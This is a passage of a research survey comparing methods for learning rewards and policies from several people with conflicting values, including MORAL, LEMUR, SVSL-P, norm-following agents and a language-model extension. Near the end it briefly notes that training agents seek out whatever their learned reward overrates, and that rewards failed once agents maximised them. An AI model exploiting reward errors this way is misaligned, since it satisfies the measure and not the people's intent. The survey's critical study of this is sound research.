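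The method assumes a single true reward, so it is a poor fit for experts who disagree. If someone declared tight bounds for both the helper and the cleaner, the learner would keep only rewards under which both look nearly optimal, and these may reflect little of what either one wants. It is also impossible to tell from the demonstrations alone whether an expert who ignores dirty tiles is careless or has other priorities.

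Whoever sets the declared bounds also has power over the result. Suppose two drivers each know one of two equally good shortcuts, so that each really falls one minute short. If someone declares a bound of 1 for the first driver but 0.2 for the second, the selected reward values the second driver's shortcut at 1 and the first driver's at only 0.2. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while monitoring performance. That works if there is an independent measure of performance, but when people disagree about what counts as good behaviour, choosing the measure raises the same disagreement.

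## Should the result be one policy or one for each group of people?

MORAL produces a single policy, tuned to one judge's answers. A shared robot needs a single policy, but a navigation app can give each driver a different route, so nobody has to accept a compromise. Two methods from 2026, LEMUR and SVSL-P, return several policies.

### How LEMUR trains a set of policies

LEMUR trains six policies together. Before it asks anyone a question, the agent explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps and earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This gives the experts varied behaviour to compare. In Adikari and colleagues' design, the learner then repeats four steps:

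1. Each expert compares pairs of short clips from the exploration phase, and the learner updates that expert's reward model.
2. The learner goes back through its stored experience and recalculates every reward with the new models.
3. The six policies act in the environment and add their experience to a shared store.
4. Each policy trains on experience from the store, using its own weighted sum of the experts' rewards.

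The recalculation matters because the training algorithm reuses old experience. Suppose an early reward model gave a step +0.5 and the revised model gives it −0.2. Without the recalculation, the policies would still be trained as if that step were good. On a simulated running robot, leaving out the recalculation lowered returns modestly. Removing the shared store hurt performance more than leaving out either the recalculation or the exploration phase.

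Revising the rewards during training should help with the problem that Adikari and colleagues saw in MORAL's frozen rewards, but only partly. LEMUR's reward models are updated with more of the experts' answers as training goes on, but the clips all come from the exploration phase, so the experts never see what the trained policies do.

### Two sets of weights

LEMUR uses one set of weights to describe what each expert wants and another to set how much each expert counts. For example, a simulated hopping robot has three underlying rewards, for speed, jump height and saving energy. Adikari and colleagues gave expert A weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on these, and expert B weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Each policy has its own weights on the two experts, and the table shows the resulting weights on the underlying rewards.

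| Weight on expert A / expert B | Speed | Height | Saving energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

No weighting of the experts puts more than 0.20 on saving energy. As in MORAL, weighting the experts cannot introduce a priority that none of them has.

LEMUR starts with six evenly spaced sets of weights between experts and adjusts them during training to cover the trade-offs better, although fixed weights worked just as well on the running robot. Six policies give a spacing of 0.2 with two experts, but the same spacing with four experts would take 56. Adikari and colleagues still used six.

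Adikari and colleagues give the learner the weights inside each expert's preferences, and the learner varies them slightly from one question to the next. An expert with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on saving energy might have to say which clip would be better if the weights were 0.53 and 0.47. Answers about different mixtures help the learner to tell the underlying rewards apart. A person probably couldn't work out such an answer, though a program can. But LEMUR can work without the weights. When Adikari and colleagues replaced the reward models with ordinary ones that never use them, the policies still improved by both experts' standards, though returns were lower and varied more.

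### What happens when the experts disagree more?

To test LEMUR under growing conflict, Adikari and colleagues moved the two experts' weights further apart on the running robot. The weights on speed and saving energy started at 0.6/0.4 for one expert and 0.4/0.6 for the other, then moved to 0.75/0.25 and 0.25/0.75, and finally to 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the same method trained on the true rewards scores 1, LEMUR stayed above 0.9 for both experts at every level. On the hopping robot at the usual level of conflict, it reached 81 to 87 per cent of the return obtained with the true rewards. At a higher level, it reached 86 to 97 per cent.

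So LEMUR can still learn what each expert wants when their preferences are very different. The test barely measures compromise, because it again counts only the best of the six policies for each expert. A set with one specialist policy for each expert would get a perfect score however much the experts disagreed.

The experts in the usual setting for the running robot also conflict less than its description, fast running against a slow gait, suggests. In a side experiment, Adikari and colleagues report that the same policy scored 2,428 by the first expert's standard and 1,548 by the second's. Given the experts' weights, the policy must have earned about 4,189 for speed and lost about 213 for energy use before weighting. By the second expert's standard, it therefore gained 1,676 from speed and lost only 128 to energy use, so this expert also favors fast running. Even with weights of 0.1 for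 speed and 0.9 for energy use, the same run would gain 419 and lose 192.

This makes it harder to attribute the two pooling agents' failure on this robot to conflicting feedback, as Adikari and colleagues do. Two experts who both want speed should seldom contradict each other, so a single reward fitted to their merged answers should still favour running fast. The plain average of their two learned rewards is also a sensible target, and one of LEMUR's six policies starts training on nearly the same mixture. Each pooling agent trains only one policy, so it lacks the varied experience that six policies add to the shared store. This may have hurt the pooling agents more than the merging did.

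A better test of compromise would score the same run by both experts' standards. Adikari and colleagues report one such score, which gives the worse-off expert two-thirds of the weight. LEMUR's best run scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for the rival method PbMORL. However, they report this score only for the running robot, where there is little to compromise about. A score for the hopping robot, whose experts differ more, would be more informative.

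### One policy that takes the weights as input

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (PbMORL), Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, instead of keeping a fixed set of policies. *Promptable Behaviors* also uses such a policy, but PbMORL learns the reward functions too. The expert compares two clips under stated weights, and the learner fits one reward vector to all the answers.

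Mu and colleagues train the policy with an existing algorithm, Envelope Q-learning. It estimates a vector of future returns for each action, and when it updates the policy for one set of weights, it also considers behaviour found under other weights. Suppose training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has found a route worth 8 on one objective and 3 on the other. Training with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can use that route immediately, at a value of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. The resulting policies did about as well as ones trained on the true rewards on standard test problems, and better in simulated energy-management and motorway-driving tasks.

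PbMORL is demanding for the expert, who must be able to judge clips under any weights, including ones they disagree with. Drago and colleagues observe that stating the weights, or asking about one objective at a time, effectively turns the problem back into a single-objective one. With fixed weights, any two clips can be ranked, so the learner cannot detect when an expert is torn between them.

Stated weights have an advantage when several people answer. If one person prefers the fast clip with a weight of 0.8 on speed and another prefers the slow clip with a weight of 0.3, the same reward vector can explain both answers. When Adikari and colleagues adapted PbMORL for several experts, they pooled the answers and attributed its weaker results to averaging over conflicting answers. But a model that is given the weights behind each answer shouldn't need to average. On the running robot, the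 pooled model's learned rewards had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true rewards, about the same as LEMUR's 0.71. On the hopping robot, the pooled model's correlation was only 0.51, compared with 0.95 for LEMUR, but it isn't clear that conflicting answers were the cause.

### Grouping people by value system

LEMUR would need a separate reward model for each person, so 28 models for 28 people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called SVSL-P. Like the method for learning value systems in the previous section, SVSL-P learns a shared grounding, with one reward function for each named value. It also groups people with similar weights into clusters and finds a policy for each cluster.

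Everyone answers two kinds of question about a pair of trajectories: which is better on each value, and which they prefer overall. Three scores, each between 0 and 1, describe how well the result fits the answers:

- Coherence is the share of answers about a value that the learned reward for that value reproduces, averaged over people.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's overall preferences that their cluster's weights reproduce, again averaged over people.
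- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree.

If a cluster's weights reproduce nine of ten answers from one member and seven of ten from another, representativeness for those two people is 0.8. If two clusters rank every pair the same way, conciseness is 0 and one of them is redundant.

The learner first tries to make coherence as high as possible. Subject to that, it minimises

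(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Raising conciseness from 0 to 1 can at most halve this score, while perfect representativeness reduces it to zero. Fitting people's answers therefore affects the score much more than keeping the groups distinct.

SVSL-P starts from a fixed set of answers and fits rewards, weights and clusters until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85. It then repeats these steps:

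1. The agent acts in the environment, each time using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster, and stores its experience.
2. At regular intervals, the learner shows pairs of trajectories from this experience to a random group of people, who answer both kinds of question.
3. The learner moves each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce their answers.
4. It adjusts the value rewards and the clusters' weights to fit the answers better, and merges clusters whose weights are almost the same.
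5. It recalculates the stored rewards, as LEMUR does, and trains a PbMORL-style policy on them.

After training, giving the policy a cluster's weights produces that cluster's behaviour. Unlike LEMUR, SVSL-P collects people's feedback on what the current policies do.

### How well did the clusters work?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on a version of the Firefighters environment with 15 simulated people, and on the Multivalued Car environment with 28. In the Multivalued Car environment, a car drives across a grid of roads with three values to serve: achievement, by reaching its destination; safety, by respecting pedestrians; and comfort, by avoiding bumpy areas. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The utility loss is the most that anyone could lose, whatever their weights, by using the best of the cluster policies instead of the best policy on a reference front.

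| | Firefighters, SVSL-P | Firefighters, PbMORL | Car, SVSL-P | Car, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Coherence, lowest value | 0.951 | 0.863 | 0.748 | 0.649 |
| Coherence, highest value | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Utility loss | 0.174 | 1.240 | 1.522 | 1.784 |

SVSL-P fits people's answers better than PbMORL in both environments, but only slightly better in the car environment. PbMORL was not designed to find groups, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each person to the set that fit best. SVSL-P also gets direct answers about each value, which should help its coherence.

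In Firefighters, only 47.1 per cent of SVSL-P's cluster weights produced a policy on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8 per cent for PbMORL. Even so, the utility loss of 0.174 means that the cluster policies came close to the front, since a good run lasts about ten steps and earns at most 1 per step on each value. A more serious problem is that some clusters ended up with the same policy, although the method is meant to produce one for each group. The conciseness of 0.049 also suggests that some clusters were barely distinct, because it means that the two most similar ones disagreed on only about 5 per cent of pairs.

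The questions about current behaviour were essential. An earlier version of the method, which learns only from the fixed set of answers, reached a representativeness of 0.915 in Firefighters, almost as high as PbMORL's. However, policies trained on its rewards were useless, with a utility loss of about 47. The rewards predicted people's answers about old trajectories but failed when an agent tried to maximise them.

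SVSL-P requires far too many answers for real people to give. With the settings for Firefighters, each person answers three questions about each of roughly 88,000 pairs on average. At nine seconds per answer, the rate in LEMUR's human trial, that would take 660 hours per person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the feedback as less demanding than PbMORL's because nobody has to judge under someone else's weights. The questions are easier, but SVSL-P needs about 4 million answers in total, compared with 1.5 million for PbMORL. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that the number has to come down before the method can be used in practice.

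### Do real people fall into such groups?

The simulated people all shared the same true rewards and differed only in their weights, as SVSL-P assumes. The best evidence about real people comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), which applied the earlier version of SVSL-P to a survey of 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller chose between two routes nine times, and the three values were saving time, saving money and comfort. The study involved no policies.

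One set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices, and a separate set for each of three clusters of people reproduced 84.5 per cent. The gain is about one more answer for every three people. Each person's nine answers were used both to assign them to a cluster and to measure the fit, so some improvement would have appeared even if the clusters were meaningless.

There is some independent evidence that the clusters are meaningful. The learner had no data on why people were travelling, yet 23 per cent of the 88 people in the cluster of those who cared most about time were on business, compared with 9 per cent of all travellers. That is about 20 business travellers, where one would expect 8. Shoppers were twice as common as average among the 38 people in the cluster of those who cared about money, but this is a difference of only about three people.

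The largest cluster, with about 262 people, or two-thirds of the travellers, put nearly all its weight on comfort, but this may overstate how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better on only one of these, which happened in 28 per cent of cases, the learner could rank the two routes in either order. They suspect that it used this freedom to fit choices that the other values couldn't explain. If so, "comfort" partly stands for whatever else influenced those choices.

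Loosening the meanings of the values improved the fit more than adding groups did. When the learner no longer had to put coherence first, a single set of weights reproduced 89.5 per cent of choices, but the reward for saving time agreed with its definition in only 64 per cent of cases. A single network with no named values reproduced 96.4 per cent of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of simple values. Part of the improvement may not be real, because a flexible network can memorise some of the answers. Still, if one reward for everyone can fit better than three sets of weights, some of the apparent disagreement between groups may come from forcing everyone's preferences into a weighted sum.

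### Do people have to agree on what the values mean?

The train study couldn't test whether people share a grounding, because the researchers defined the three values themselves. They argue that a near-consensus on meanings exists in many settings, and the 2026 paper gives medicine as an example. Without that consensus, people's weights would be hard to compare. The researchers concede that the assumption of a shared grounding may fail in multicultural societies.

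Such a failure would lower coherence, but a low score can also mean that the learner hasn't learned the reward well. Suppose half the people think a car is safe if it keeps its distance from pedestrians, and the other half think it is safe if it never brakes suddenly. If the two halves give opposite answers on 40 per cent of pairs, no shared reward for safety can have a coherence above 0.8. In the car environment, however, coherence for comfort was only 0.748 even though every simulated person meant exactly the same thing by comfort.

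Learning a separate reward for each expert, as LEMUR and MORAL do, avoids assuming that everyone means the same thing by each value, but it takes more data per person. One could combine the approaches by clustering people first by what they mean by each value (their "groundings") and then by how they weigh the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings that differ between people as future work.

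Averages can also hide a badly served minority. The 38 money-conscious train travellers are about a tenth of the sample. If their cluster's weights predicted their choices no better than chance, overall representativeness would fall by only about 3 percentage points. Also reporting the score of the worst-served cluster would reveal this.

### When everyone has to share one policy

Having a policy for each group settles a disagreement only if each group can use its own. A set of traffic lights can't follow one policy for commuters and another for pedestrians at the same time. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) studies a case where a single agent controls access to an intersection. It uses several objectives to give road users more control over the system, but the agent still has to combine their preferences into one decision at a time. Even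 if SVSL-P identifies four value systems accurately, a fire crew still has to choose one response to each fire.

When people share a space, someone has to choose from the set of policies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set that contains a nearly optimal policy for every rule in a family of ways to combine people's returns. The rules range from taking the average to taking the return of the worst-off person.

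Suppose only two policies are available, with returns of (4, 4) and (2, 9) for two people. The second has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 4, but the first is better for the worst-off person, who gets 4 instead of 2. A menu with only the first policy is optimal for someone who cares about the worst-off, and gives someone who cares about the average 73 per cent of the best possible result. One policy is enough if that is acceptable. Otherwise the menu needs both, and choosing between them involves the same disagreement about fairness as before.

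Even when each person can have their own policy, one person's policy may affect other people. In the car environment, a passenger who cares mostly about achievement gets a policy that takes more risks with pedestrians. The pedestrians are part of the simulated environment, so nobody collects their preferences about this risk. Separate policies can also interfere with each other. If a navigation app sends every driver who values time down the same fast road, that road may become congested. LEMUR and SVSL-P train each policy as if it were the only one in use, so neither method would account for this interference.

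## How has the ethical behaviour of these systems been tested?

An agent can match a judge's preferred trade-off exactly and still treat people badly. The standard used in a test determines whether the test reveals this. Many tests measure how well an agent satisfies preferences that the researchers programmed into a simulated judge. Others count violations from a list, such as vases broken or pedestrians hit. In a few, researchers ask real people what they think is right.

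The main tests of MORAL, LEMUR and SVSL-P measure how well each method matches simulated preferences. Because the researchers know these preferences, the tests are good at exposing failures of learning. But they can't show that the preferences were worth learning. If the simulated judge wants the agent to ignore people in need, an agent that ignores them gets a perfect score. Peschl and colleagues also counted broken vases in the delivery task, but this covers only one kind of violation.

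### Ethics shaping

Researchers were counting violations before MORAL. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) wanted to spare designers from foreseeing every ethical problem. The designer of a shopping robot, for example, would not have to write rules about lost children or wet floors. Wu and Lin assumed that most people behave ethically whatever else they are doing, so recordings of ordinary behaviour can teach an agent what to avoid.

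Their method estimates a policy from the human data and compares it with the agent's policy:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent gets a penalty for taking it.
- If people usually take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent gets a bonus for taking it.
- In all other cases the reward stays the same.

The penalty or bonus is proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. Suppose a robot runs into a baby half the time and goes round it the other half, while people run into the baby 2 per cent of the time. The divergence is 1.27, so the penalty for running into the baby is 1.27 times a constant that the designer sets. As the robot's behaviour approaches people's, the penalty shrinks to zero.

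Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on three tasks, comparing it with the same learning algorithm without shaping.

| Task | Main goal | Ethical measure | Result with ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | Cross a room quickly to fetch milk | Quiet babies hurt, crying babies soothed | Better on both counts |
| Driving and Avoiding | Avoid collisions in traffic | Injured cats hit | Far fewer cats hit, with no significant change in collisions |
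| Driving and Rescuing | Avoid collisions in traffic | Elderly people with dementia picked up | More people rescued, with slightly lower reward |

In the first task, the agent soothed more babies than the "human" policy did. However, Wu and Lin generated the human data with a program instead of recording people. The program walked at random while following ethical rules, which it did with a probability of 95 per cent in the milk task. The ethical measures assessed how well the agent followed the same rules. So the experiments show that the method can pass rules from data to an agent, but they don't test the assumption that ordinary human behaviour is ethical.

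The rules are also debatable. In Driving and Avoiding, the program that generated the data gave avoiding injured cats priority over avoiding collisions with other cars. Many people would reverse that order, but a system that follows it scores well when success is measured by the number of cats hit.

### A guarantee from written values

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, raise two objections to learning ethics from behaviour. An agent that copies people learns their habits, which may not be ethical. What it learns also contains no explicit statement of the moral considerations involved, so nobody can inspect or reason about them. The researchers think this matters most for norms that an agent must never break. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it.

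They therefore start from a written definition of a moral value and turn it into a reward. The definition covers what the agent must or must not do, and what is praiseworthy but not required. In their running example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can save time by throwing the rubbish aside, which may hurt someone, or carry it to a bin.

The designer then adds the ethical reward to the agent's ordinary reward, with a weight large enough that the best policy is always ethical. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 work that builds on this idea, explains that the method uses the smallest weight that guarantees this, and that any standard algorithm can then train the agent.

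*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to several values ranked by strict priority. It defines a policy as ethical if the policy respects this ranking. It then proves that in any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes every optimal policy ethical.

The proof is easiest to follow with two values, safety ranked above achievement, which here means reaching the agent's own goal. Achievement has a weight of 1. Each less safe policy has an exchange rate, which is the achievement it gains over the ethical policy for each unit of safety it loses. If a policy gains 4 points of achievement and loses 7.5 points of safety, its rate is 4/7.5, or 0.53, and any weight on safety above 0.53 makes it worse than the ethical policy. A finite environment has only finitely many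 deterministic policies, so there is a highest rate, and the weight on safety only has to exceed it. With more values, the proof merges the lower-ranked ones into a single reward and repeats the argument.

The algorithm finds the weights by listing candidate policies and then using linear programming, a construction that Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts later adopted.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this approach in the car environment later used for SVSL-P, ranking safety first, comfort second and achievement last. A car optimised only for achievement scored 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. Each pedestrian hit subtracts 10 points, so the car hit an average of three pedestrians in every four runs. The algorithm set weights of 1 on achievement, 0.75 on comfort and 0.55 on safety. With these weights, a simple learning algorithm found a policy that avoided all pedestrians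 and bumpy areas but reached the destination about four steps later than the achievement-only car. Safety has the smallest weight although it ranks first, because the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is already large compared with the time the car could save.

Computing time limits the method to small problems. In a synthetic environment with a grid size of 7, finding the weights took 6 seconds with four values and 4.8 hours with seven. Almost all of this time went into listing the policies. After that, computing the weights for a different ranking of the values takes about a hundredth of a second. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) developed an approximate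 version of the method for several agents that learn at once, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*.

The theorem assumes that someone has supplied correct rewards and a complete ranking of the values. In the car environment, the safety reward counts collisions but ignores near misses, so a car that speeds past a pedestrian with one cell to spare is rated perfectly safe. MORAL learns rewards from demonstrations, so careful drivers could teach an agent to keep its distance even if nobody thought to list near misses, but no theorem guarantees that the agent will learn this.

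Applying the theorem to learned rewards would not combine these strengths, even in a small environment. Suppose two policies are equally safe, but errors in the learned safety reward make their safety scores differ by 0.001, and the policy with the lower safety score earns 4 more points elsewhere. To respect the ranking, the weight on safety would have to exceed 4,000, and the agent would give up those 4 points for a safety improvement that doesn't exist.

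### Explicit norms for neural networks

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a neural network may not find. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested how well neural networks learn to follow written norms. They observe that most earlier work on norms in deep reinforcement learning, including MORAL, relies on implicit or observed norms rather than explicit obligations, permissions, prohibitions and priorities. Explicit norms are easier to audit because people can read them.

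Their agents play a small version of Pac-Man with two ghosts. As in the earlier restraining bolts, an automaton tracks each norm and the agent receives a penalty for each violation. The agent's network also receives the state of every automaton as input, which shows, for example, whether a deadline is still running.

Listing every policy that some set of weights would select is infeasible in a game this large. Neufeld and colleagues report that the earlier method needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find the weights for two norms on the small merchant map. For each set of norms, they therefore train agents with 100 different sets of penalties and keep the set whose agents' behaviour scores best.

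The score also relaxes the strict ranking. If a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions, a strict ranking means the car never drives, because driving always carries some risk. In the main experiments, compliance with the top norm counts ten times as much as compliance with the next. A policy can therefore break the top norm in a further 1 per cent of games if this reduces violations of the next norm by more than 10 percentage points.

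The table shows results for agents that had to avoid eating ghosts. In the last two rows, a second norm outranks this ban and requires the agent to eat one ghost before its score reaches 100. The best possible agent would then eat exactly one. PPO is the algorithm that MORAL uses, and DQN (deep Q-network) is an older one that estimates the value of each action. Each row averages 20 separately trained agents.

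| Norms and algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which it missed the deadline | Games won | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms, PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts, PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat one by the deadline, then no more, PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Eat one by the deadline, then no more, DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

PPO handled the conflict between the norms well. With the same norms and penalties, the DQN agents missed the deadline in two games out of five and lost most of their games, though Neufeld and colleagues had tuned the penalties for PPO. An agent may not learn to follow the norms it is given, so its behaviour still has to be tested.

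Another experiment shows how a count of violations can mislead. The norms forbade eating orange ghosts but permitted eating blue ones. PPO agents ate fewer orange ghosts per game than DQN agents (0.02 compared with 0.05). But PPO agents also ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without any norms, while DQN agents ate 1.90. The PPO agents avoided forbidden ghosts partly by giving up permitted ones, which a count of violations doesn't show. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

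The objection to implicit norms applies to MORAL, because nobody can read a norm about vases in its reward networks. Peschl and colleagues could confirm that the agent had learned to avoid vases only because they already knew to count them. If the experts had shared some other habit that nobody thought to count, the agent might have learned it unnoticed. But written norms have a similar problem. Neufeld and colleagues count violations of the same norms that they penalize in training, so their test cannot reveal harms missing from the list. They also assume that the agent always receives correct information about events such as a ghost being eaten. That assumption is easy to meet in a video game, but it would be hard to meet for a norm like "do not humiliate anyone".

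### What people mean by respect

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) had 21 people watch an agent in a small grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. The agent could pick apples, collect rubbish and walk into its neighbours' orchards, and each participant had to decide whether it was acting respectfully.

The system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, builds a reward model for one person through a conversation:

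1. It picks a few runs in which the agent behaves in very different ways, and the person explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the person cares about and suggests others, such as whether the agent steals apples. The person can then revise their explanations.
3. The system asks about further runs that it finds hard to classify.
4. The language model uses all the person's explanations to label new runs as respectful or not.

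The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Each participant then labelled 50 runs, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward model. They repeated the study with nine other people and a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to choose whom to hit.

The table compares the system with three alternatives. The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful runs and the accuracy on disrespectful runs, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. The figures for the driving dilemmas are ordinary accuracy.

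| Reward model | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, trained on 30 of their labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The results for respect are direct evidence for keeping people's rewards separate. The pooled network, trained on 630 labels, did no better than guessing, while networks trained on one person's 30 labels did somewhat better. Participants relied on 12 different features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants used the same set. People agreed more in the driving dilemmas, and pooling did little or no harm there. When the networks were given pictures of the dilemmas, the pooled one was more accurate, at 77 per cent compared with 67 per cent for the separate ones. Whether separate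 rewards are worth the extra data therefore seems to depend on how much people disagree about the issue.

Some participants' judgements depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent collected rubbish before picking apples, or whether a neighbour had entered its orchard first. MORAL's reward networks score one step at a time, so they can't represent such judgements unless the state includes a record of earlier events.

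The benefit of the dialogue is harder to assess. Several participants changed their idea of respect during the conversation, sometimes because of the language model's suggestions, and they labelled the test runs afterwards. The model built from first explanations used only what people had said before reflecting, so part of its 9-point deficit may come from predicting views they no longer held. The system may also have partly created the views it then predicted. All the participants came from one university, and the oldest was 39.

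Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on any of these reward models. They cite earlier research in which a trained agent was about as accurate as its reward model, and suggest that their results should carry over to trained agents. The results of SVSL-P give reason to doubt this. In Firefighters, the rewards it learned from a fixed set of answers predicted over 90 per cent of the simulated people's preferences, but agents trained on them were useless. A model with a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent misjudges about one run in three when half the runs are disrespectful, and an agent in training tends to seek out whatever its reward model overrates.

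Other studies with people cover only part of the problem. The 2025 survey of Swiss train travellers used real choices but didn't train an agent. Bıyık and colleagues asked people to judge robot behaviour produced from their own answers, but the tasks didn't involve conflicting moral views.

### Toy environments and missing benchmarks

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed 62 papers published before January 2024 and sorted the test settings of 34 of them into categories. Only two papers used even moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart electricity grid and one of financial markets. Most of the rest used grid worlds, simple games or examples invented for a single paper. MORAL appears in the largest specific category, which covers agents that must move around while pursuing conflicting goals or values.

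They found very few settings that more than one team had used. Four papers used the game about rubbish on the way to work, but all four came from the same team. As a result, researchers mostly compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component, as Wu and Lin did, which is a weaker test than comparing them with other ethical methods.

Vishwanath and colleagues also doubt whether some of the examples concern ethics at all. In one, a robot chef learns to cook meals that its owner will like. Most of the papers do not specify who decides what counts as ethical. The review has no separate count of simulated judges, but the main experiments with MORAL, LEMUR and SVSL-P all used them. In the same year, Deschamps and colleagues likewise called the ethical side of multi-objective reinforcement learning underexplored.

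Testing has improved slightly since then. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built their car environment in 2023 because they knew of no benchmark with several moral values, and by 2026 the SVSL-P team had adopted it. Several teams have now used a version of Pac-Man that bans eating ghosts. But both environments are still small, and the researchers decide what counts as a violation.

A benchmark with labels from outside the research team would make violation counts more informative. The best-known candidate is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a set of text adventure games in which the player can often get ahead by lying, causing harm or seizing power, and its labels mark such actions. The 2024 review includes MACHIAVELLI but doesn't list it among the papers on multi-objective reinforcement learning. The teams that developed MORAL, LEMUR and SVSL-P ran their main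 tests elsewhere and have not published results for those methods on MACHIAVELLI.

MACHIAVELLI would suit a multi-reward agent fairly well, because the game score and each kind of harm could be separate components of the reward vector. It would still measure violations from a list, though not one written by the agent's designers. Language models produced most of the labels, so a good score would show agreement with those models' judgements rather than directly with people's.

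### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would need several people who genuinely disagree to provide the demonstrations or comparisons, and people to judge what the trained agents do. Some of the judges should have had no part in the training, because an agent can please the people who taught it and still offend others. The orchard world would be a good place to start, because real people are known to disagree about what respect requires there.

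The judges could watch pairs of runs from two agents without knowing which agent produced which run. If people prefer one agent's runs 60 per cent of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At nine seconds per answer, the rate in LEMUR's human trial, 200 comparisons would take only half an hour in total. Answers from the same person are not independent, so it would be better to ask many people for a few comparisons each.

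The comparison should include an agent trained on everyone's pooled answers, one trained on a carefully hand-written reward, and another multi-reward method. All the methods should get the same human data and amount of training. The researchers should also repeat the whole procedure several times, starting from learning the rewards, because a good result from one set of learned rewards could be luck.

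Some test situations should contain problems that neither the demonstrations nor the list of violations covered. For example, a neighbour in the orchard world could get stuck and need help. An agent that has learned something general about respect might help, while one that has learned to stay in its own orchard would not. The researchers should count missed chances to do good, along with violations and progress on the main task, so that an agent can't score well by doing as little as possible.

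*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 critique of existing methods, suggests choosing policies that meet a minimum threshold on each virtue. This would also work as a test if researchers set the thresholds before seeing any results. They could also set a threshold for each group of judges, so that an agent can't pass with majority approval if one group finds it unacceptable.

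## Do these methods carry over to language models?

The same mathematics applies to language models, but they usually learn from different data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that lacks only a reward. At each step the model adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the longer text becomes the next state.

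| Delivery task | Language model |
|---|---|
| State: the layout of the grid | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action: a move | The next token |
| Trajectory: a run of 50 steps | A complete response |
| Experts | Raters |
| Reward vector: one reward per expert | A few base rewards that all raters share |
| Weights: one set, from the judge | One set for each user |

Some parts of these methods are easier with language models. Adding a token to a text always produces the same new text, so a model can in principle match the weighted product of several experts' distributions exactly. The learner can also generate responses specifically for a comparison, whereas MORAL has to search through the agent's recent runs. But raters usually compare responses instead of writing their own, and without demonstrations the learner has to get both the rewards and the weights from comparisons.

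### Finding the base rewards

A separate reward model for each user would typically need thousands of answers from that person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, avoid this with a method called PReF. It assumes that user i's reward for response y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

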